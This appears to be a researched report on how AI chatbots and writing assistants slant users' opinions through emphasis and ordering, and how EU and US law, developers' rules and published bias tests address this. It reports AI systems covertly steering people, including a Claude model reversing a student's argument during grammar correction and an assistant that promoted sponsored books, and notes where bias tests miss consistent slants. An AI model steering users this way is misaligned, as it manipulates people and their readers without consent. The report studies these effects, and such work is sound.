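After a warning, the default lost some of its measured effect but kept more than half. Loewenstein and colleagues conclude that defaults can work without deception. The published percentages imply that each group had only 104 to 133 people, which gives a 95% margin of error of at least 8 points. The true loss could therefore be zero or much larger than the measured 7 points.

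Later studies also mostly found that disclosure does little to weaken a nudge. Bruns, Fillon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing transparent and covert nudges*, combined 23 publications with 15,855 participants and found that disclosed nudges changed behaviour slightly more than undisclosed ones (g = 0.12, 95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.23, where g is a version of d adjusted for small samples). This advantage is doubtful. Two methods of correcting for unpublished results reduced it to about zero, though a third raised it to 0.40, and the studies that included a no-nudge group showed no significant difference. Only one of the experiments with real stakes in Michaelsen's review found that disclosure reduced a nudge's effect. In that experiment, disclosure lowered the share of people who gave part of a 50-cent bonus to charity from 62% to 50%.

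These results are a weak guide to chatbots. About 88% of the effects in Bruns and colleagues' analysis concern defaults, and only two come from field experiments. In one of the few trials to test order, Zhuo, Ratajczak and colleagues (2023) showed 1,842 people an online supermarket with products listed randomly, by carbon footprint without saying so, or by carbon footprint with an explanation (*Testing the impact of overt and covert ordering interventions on sustainable consumption choices*). The shares of sustainable choices were 59.5%, 58.8% and 59.6% respectively (Food Standards Agency, *Testing ordering interventions*). Ordering by carbon footprint had no detectable effect even without disclosure, so the trial can't show whether disclosure would weaken such an effect.

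Many participants also failed to understand the disclosures. Michaelsen reports that in several studies, about half or fewer correctly answered simple questions about them. In two others, about a third of people noticed a preselected option, and nearly 60% did when a message pointed it out. The experiments therefore show the effect of disclosing a nudge, which is not always the same as the effect of people being aware of it.

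Researchers often nudged people towards answering extra questions, and some used the disclosure to ask for help as well. One message told participants that by going along "you guarantee that we will be able to accomplish our research objectives". If disclosure weakened the nudge, participants' wish to help could have hidden the effect.

More detailed disclosure might not help people resist either. In a review of 87 tests described by the Center for Social Norms and Behavioral Dynamics, revealing how a nudge works was the only kind of disclosure that seemed to increase the nudge's effect. Most nudges in this literature involve small stakes, so people may have had little reason to resist them. Michaelsen suspects that the effect of disclosure depends on whether the nudge fits people's own values. That would help explain why warnings worked better against chatbots that argued against people's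 political views.

Supporters of public health nudges welcome the finding that disclosure leaves the effect intact, because it allows officials to be honest. The finding is less welcome to users who hoped disclosure would protect them, and it is ambiguous about consent. People who understood the disclosure and still followed the nudge may have been content to do so, or they may have wanted to correct for it and failed. In Loewenstein and colleagues' study, the pre-ticked boxes had no effect on people's overall goal for their care, where more than three-quarters preferred comfort. This hints that people may be able to disregard a default when they know what they want.

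An experiment could separate these possibilities by giving people a way to refuse. Researchers would disclose a chatbot's slant, check that people understood it and let them switch to a balanced answer. Those who understood the slant and kept the slanted version would have met both conditions in the first premise, even if their opinions then shifted. If most people switched, that would be good evidence that users of the same chatbot without this option had not agreed to its influence.

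### People who read what users write

Even a perfect system of disclosure and consent would cover only the people who use the tool. A writing assistant also affects whoever reads its users' posts, reviews and letters. In the study by Röttger and colleagues, for example, AI use made writers' opinions seem more extreme to readers, who had no say in whether the writers used it.

The 2023 social media experiment gives a sense of the possible scale. With the favourable assistant, 45% of sentences called social media good, compared with 28% without help. If a quarter of the writers on a forum used that assistant and everyone wrote the same amount, the share across the forum would be:

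0.25 × 45% + 0.75 × 28% = 32%

A reader who had never used an assistant would then see favourable sentences 32% of the time instead of 28%. An ordinary assistant would probably be less slanted, but far more than a quarter of the writers might use one.

Readers have no say in the parents, teachers and books that help shape a columnist's views, just as they have no say in an AI assistant's influence on a writer. The difference is that many more writers can share the same assistant. Someone who reads twenty letters in favour of closing the main street will reasonably count them as twenty separate judgments. If the same assistant suggested the main argument to all twenty writers, the letters are weaker evidence of what the town thinks, and the reader has no way to tell.

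Labelling AI-assisted writing would help readers only a little, because most writers would not know that the assistant had a slant and so could not disclose it. Users can turn off a writing assistant, but readers could avoid its influence only by no longer reading what other people write. Yeung contrasts a speed hump, which slows one or two cars at a time, with a single change to an algorithm, which can affect millions of people at once. She argues that treating such influence as a series of private agreements misses what is at stake for democracy.

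## What laws and developers' own rules require

The European Union's AI Act bans harmful manipulation and requires companies to label some AI output. Its Digital Services Act regulates online platforms and search engines, and its consumer law bans hidden payments for a higher ranking. Lawmakers wrote none of these rules to govern which argument a chatbot presents first, so whether they apply depends on who runs the system, who paid and how much harm results.

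### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

According to the European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview by the EU's executive, the ban on harmful manipulation took effect in February 2025. It appears in Article 5(1)(a) of the Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by a think tank, uses the Commission's guidelines to set out what counts as a breach:

1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
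2. The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
3. The aim or effect is to materially distort behaviour, by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision and leading them to one they would not otherwise have made.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.
5. There is a plausible causal link between the technique, the behaviour and the harm.

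All five conditions must hold. Suppose a writing assistant like the one in the 2026 experiments leans to one side by accident, and a company offers it in Europe. It would easily meet the first condition, but the others are harder to meet.

The guidelines' examples of subliminal techniques include images that flash by too quickly to notice and messages masked by other sounds. Autocomplete suggestions are probably not subliminal, because a writer can read every word of each one and usually misses only the pattern across many of them. The guidelines interpret the word "purposefully" broadly enough that a system can break the ban even if its provider meant no harm. But they make an exception for incidental effects if the provider took appropriate steps to prevent and reduce them. A provider that had tested for political slant and tried to correct it would therefore have a better defence than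 one that had never tested for it.

Material distortion means a substantial effect that goes beyond lawful persuasion. The slanted assistants shifted a typical user's opinion only slightly, but even a small shift moves some people to the other side of a question. The guidelines draw on consumer law, where a practice only has to be likely to change an average consumer's decision. A regulator could use that standard to argue that the assistants distort behaviour, but would still have to show that a changed opinion led to a changed decision, such as a vote.

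The requirement of significant harm is the biggest obstacle. The guidelines list physical, psychological and financial harm, and weigh its severity, scale, duration and reversibility. Someone who becomes slightly more opposed to fracking has suffered none of these harms. A regulator could argue that small shifts in millions of voters' views might change a law that then harms other people, but it would struggle to prove the causal link. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that even profiling people for political targeting could affect them significantly without causing significant harm in this sense.

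The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* also call for a narrow reading of the ban, partly because violations carry the Act's highest fines. These can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. An accidental political slant is therefore very unlikely to violate the ban. A chatbot that secretly steered people in debt towards ruinous loans would be much more likely to violate it, since the financial harm would be serious and easier to trace.

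Regulators have had little time to enforce the ban. The introduction to the Future of Privacy Forum's series, *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* (2026), reported that no authority had announced any enforcement action a year after the ban took effect. It dates the power to enforce from August 2025, while the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) gives August 2026. The dates may differ because, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the chapter on penalties applied from the earlier date but enforcement started on the later one. Most member states told the Commission that they saw no need to change the list of banned practices, largely because they had no experience of applying it.

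Two other parts of the AI Act are relevant, but both concern deliberate influence. The Act classes systems as high-risk if their makers intend them to influence elections or how people vote, which means they must meet requirements on testing and human oversight. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments, postponed those requirements from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The Act also requires developers of the most powerful models to assess "systemic" risks. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these developers, published in July 2025, lists harmful manipulation among those risks but describes it as a strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour.

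### What Article 50 makes companies disclose

The Digital Omnibus kept the planned start date of 2 August 2026 for most of Article 50, the AI Act's main section on disclosure. Companies had until 2 December to start marking the output of systems already on the market.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to tell people when they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) apply this duty to chatbots but not to text autocompletion or recommender systems, because the guidelines don't count these as interacting directly with people. Under this reading, a writing assistant that only completes sentences needs no such notice. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority over how the Act is interpreted.

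Providers must also put a machine-readable mark on text, images, audio and video that their systems generate or alter. This rule covers AI summaries but not systems that only select or rank existing content, such as those that build music playlists. If a chatbot writes an answer about the street closure, the text needs the same mark whether it opens with accidents or parking. The mark identifies the text as AI-generated but doesn't indicate what comes first or what is missing.

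Marking and notice are separate duties, so autocomplete suggestions could need a mark even though they need no notice. The guidelines exempt single words, so a phone keyboard that proposes the next word would not need to mark its suggestions, but an assistant that proposes whole sentences probably would. They also exempt standard editing, such as correcting grammar, as long as it doesn't change the meaning, style or intent. The Claude model that reversed a student's argument about self-driving cars while correcting the grammar went beyond that exception. To mark only such cases, a provider would need a reliable way to detect when a correction changes the meaning.

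Article 50 gives little protection to people who read what users write with AI. Organisations and professionals must disclose AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Private individuals don't have to disclose it. If the participants in the 2023 experiment had been posting on a real forum in their own time, they could have published the assistant's arguments about social media without telling anyone where they came from.

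### The Digital Services Act and ChatGPT

Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act bars online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise materially distort their ability to make free and informed decisions. It mentions giving some choices more prominence when asking a user for a decision. This wording fits a brightly coloured "Accept" button better than the order of arguments in an AI system's answer. The article also doesn't apply to practices covered by EU consumer or data protection law.

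Article 27 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, along with any options for changing them. The Act defines these systems to include those that determine the "relative order or prominence" of information. This is the clearest reference to ordering in these laws, but it only requires platforms to disclose their ranking criteria, not the effects of those criteria. X could explain that it ranks posts by predicted engagement without mentioning that its algorithm made some users' opinions more conservative.

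Articles 25 and 27 apply to online platforms, which the Act defines as services that store users' content and spread it to the public. A private conversation with a chatbot doesn't fit that definition. On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine rather than an online platform, so its new status doesn't bring it under either article. Euronext reports that Reddit and Roblox, designated on the same day, count as platforms because they let users share content.

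A service qualifies for designation under the Digital Services Act if it reaches at least 45 million people a month in the EU. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) puts the number who use ChatGPT's search function at 159.1 million. According to *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026), the three services have until January 2027 to meet the extra obligations. These include assessing and reducing systemic risks, such as harm to civic debate and elections. *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI could be fined if it doesn't comply.

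Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the risk assessment should cover how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites sources. OpenAI will also have to publish a repository of its ads and give approved researchers access to data, which could help them study what the chatbot puts first. It is less clear how far these duties extend beyond search. Many ChatGPT answers involve no web search, and the Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service". Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could count as a related system that OpenAI must also assess, but nobody has tested that argument yet.

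Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling. If this requirement covers how ChatGPT selects sources, users should be able to get results that don't depend on their past conversations. That would address slants that differ from user to user, but not a slant in the results everyone sees.

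### Paid rankings in consumer law

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive requires traders who show search results to clearly disclose advertisements and payments for a higher ranking. It defines ranking as the relative prominence given to products, whatever technology presents them. The rule plausibly covers a chatbot that answers a shopping question with a list of books, and one that accepts payment to put a book first.

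The term "relative prominence" applies most clearly to position. It could also cover the longer and warmer descriptions that the persuasive chatbot in the Princeton experiment gave sponsored books. The caveats it attached to other books fit the term less well, but a regulator could treat the failure to disclose the payment behind them as a misleading omission. A "Sponsored" label would probably satisfy the specific rule on prominence, even though most people in the experiment who saw such a label still chose a sponsored book.

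The directive also requires many shopping services to explain the main parameters of their product rankings. Online search engines are exempt from this requirement but have a similar one under a separate regulation. The directive, including its ban on hidden payments, does not cover a political slant unless the slant affects a commercial decision, such as whether to subscribe.

### The United States

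American law takes a similar approach to paid recommendations. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive commercial practices, and the Commission has long applied it to disguised advertising. In 2013, its staff wrote to search companies calling for clear labels and visual cues to separate paid results from ordinary ones. They also said a voice assistant should disclose paid results aloud. The letters are nonbinding guidance, but the same reasoning would also apply to a chatbot.

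Section 5 also covers broken promises. If OpenAI let advertisers influence ChatGPT's answers while promising users it did not, the FTC could call the promise deceptive. An undisclosed political slant is different, because no seller is hiding a payment and the company may never have claimed to be neutral. A general law requiring chatbots to be politically neutral would probably face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment.

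The federal government has more freedom to decide what it buys. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that follow the principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The order calls for "neutral, nonpartisan tools" and tells developers not to intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments in a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write these principles into their contracts.

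The order judges a slant by whether it was intended and whether users can see it, which is nearly the reverse of judging it by its influence. A deliberate slant can pass if it is visible to users. The rule against intentional encoding doesn't cover an accidental slant that nobody can see, though such a slant could still conflict with the broader instruction that models should be neutral. The order also names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the ideology it opposes, so critics can reasonably ask whether it would treat slants in both directions alike.

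### What developers promise

Developers' documents address emphasis more directly than the laws do. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. The 2025 versions tell models not to steer users to pursue an agenda of their own, and list "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints" as one way of doing so. They also tell models to take an objective point of view by default and to describe significant perspectives fairly.

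Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, tells them to give balanced information on contested questions, to prefer neutral terms to loaded ones and not to volunteer opinions on divisive political issues. It also rules out creating false impressions through selective emphasis, even when every statement is true. One reason it gives is that Claude talks to so many people that nudging them towards its own views could have a much larger effect than one person doing the same.

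Under either document, summary B of the street closure, which left out the shops' recovery, would be a failure if a model wrote it to turn readers against the closure. The documents are less clear about a slant that serves no agenda. OpenAI's general call for objectivity and Anthropic's call for balance would still apply, but neither document sets a rule for which side comes first. Both also describe how the companies want their models to behave, which training doesn't guarantee.

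### What the tests of political bias measure

Both companies have published tests of political even-handedness. In November 2025 Anthropic described one that uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair makes the same request from opposite sides, such as an essay on why Democrats have the better healthcare policy and one on why Republicans do. Another model judges whether the two answers are equally helpful and thorough. It also records refusals and whether an answer acknowledges opposing views. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% for even-handedness and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%, compared with 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. Newer models have replaced most of these.

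The test would detect a chatbot that wrote a rich essay for one party and a thin one for the other, but not one that favored a side only when a user asked a neutral question. For example, a model could get full marks for writing equally good essays for and against closing the main street, yet still begin with accidents whenever someone asked for an overview.

OpenAI's test, published in October 2025, comes closer to measuring emphasis. It has about 500 prompts on 100 topics, written from five political angles that range from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A model scores each answer for five kinds of bias:

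- dismissing the user's view
- escalating the user's political language
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more than another
- refusing to answer without good reason

The fourth covers answers that emphasise one legitimate perspective or leave others out. But the test scores each answer separately, and only comparing many answers can show that the same side nearly always comes first. The test also left out web search, so it didn't measure how ChatGPT selects and orders sources.

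OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers in real use, including recipes and computer code, showed signs of political bias. If one answer in a hundred were political, 0.01% of all answers would be 1% of the political ones. The estimate also relies on the same scoring method, so it would miss a consistent order.

Neither test measured autocomplete, although adapting them would be fairly easy. To test order, a developer could ask for an overview of the same dispute 400 times and count how often each side came first. If the true rate were 50%, the measured rate would fall between about 45% and 55% in 95% of tests. To test a writing assistant, it could give the assistant neutral openings, such as "In my view, fracking", and count how many completions favour each side. A full test would also include drafts that already take a side.

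### One writing assistant under each set of rules

Suppose a small company sells a writing assistant in Europe and the United States. The assistant uses a large developer's model to finish people's sentences. Of its suggestions that take a side on fracking, 60% favour a ban. Nobody intended this, and the company doesn't know about it. The table shows how each rule would probably apply.

| Rule | Would it forbid the lean? | What could change the answer |
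|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5 | No, because there is no significant harm | Suggestions that lead people into serious harm |
| AI Act, Article 50 | No, though whole sentences may need a machine-readable mark | Nothing, because it doesn't regulate which side the text favours |
| Digital Services Act | No, because the assistant is neither a platform nor a search engine | Building the assistant into a platform |
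| EU consumer law and the FTC Act | No, because nobody paid for it and the company made no false claim | A hidden sponsor, or a false claim that the assistant is neutral |
| US federal procurement | Probably not, because nobody encoded it intentionally | A sale to an agency after deliberately adding a hidden lean |
| Developers' documents | It falls short of their aims, but their published tests would not detect it | Tests of the suggestions themselves |

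Suppose an outside researcher tells the company about the lean, and the company does nothing because customers like the product. The company would then find it harder to call the effect incidental under the AI Act, but the lean still causes no significant harm. If the company keeps advertising the assistant as politically neutral, it risks breaking consumer law in both Europe and the United States. That risk would be much lower for a company that had never promised neutrality. The model's developer might want the lean fixed, but its behaviour document binds the developer, not the company that sells the assistant.

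The answer changes more if Reddit puts the same assistant in its comment box, much as Jakesch and colleagues did on their mock Reddit page. The interface would then fall under Article 25, which covers designs that materially distort users' decisions, even unintentionally. A regulator would still have to show that the effect was large enough. From January 2027, Reddit will also have to assess foreseeable risks to civic debate from the design of its service, at least once a year and before launching features likely to have a critical effect on those risks. Reddit would therefore have a legal reason to measure the assistant's lean before anyone complained, but the small company selling the same assistant directly would not.
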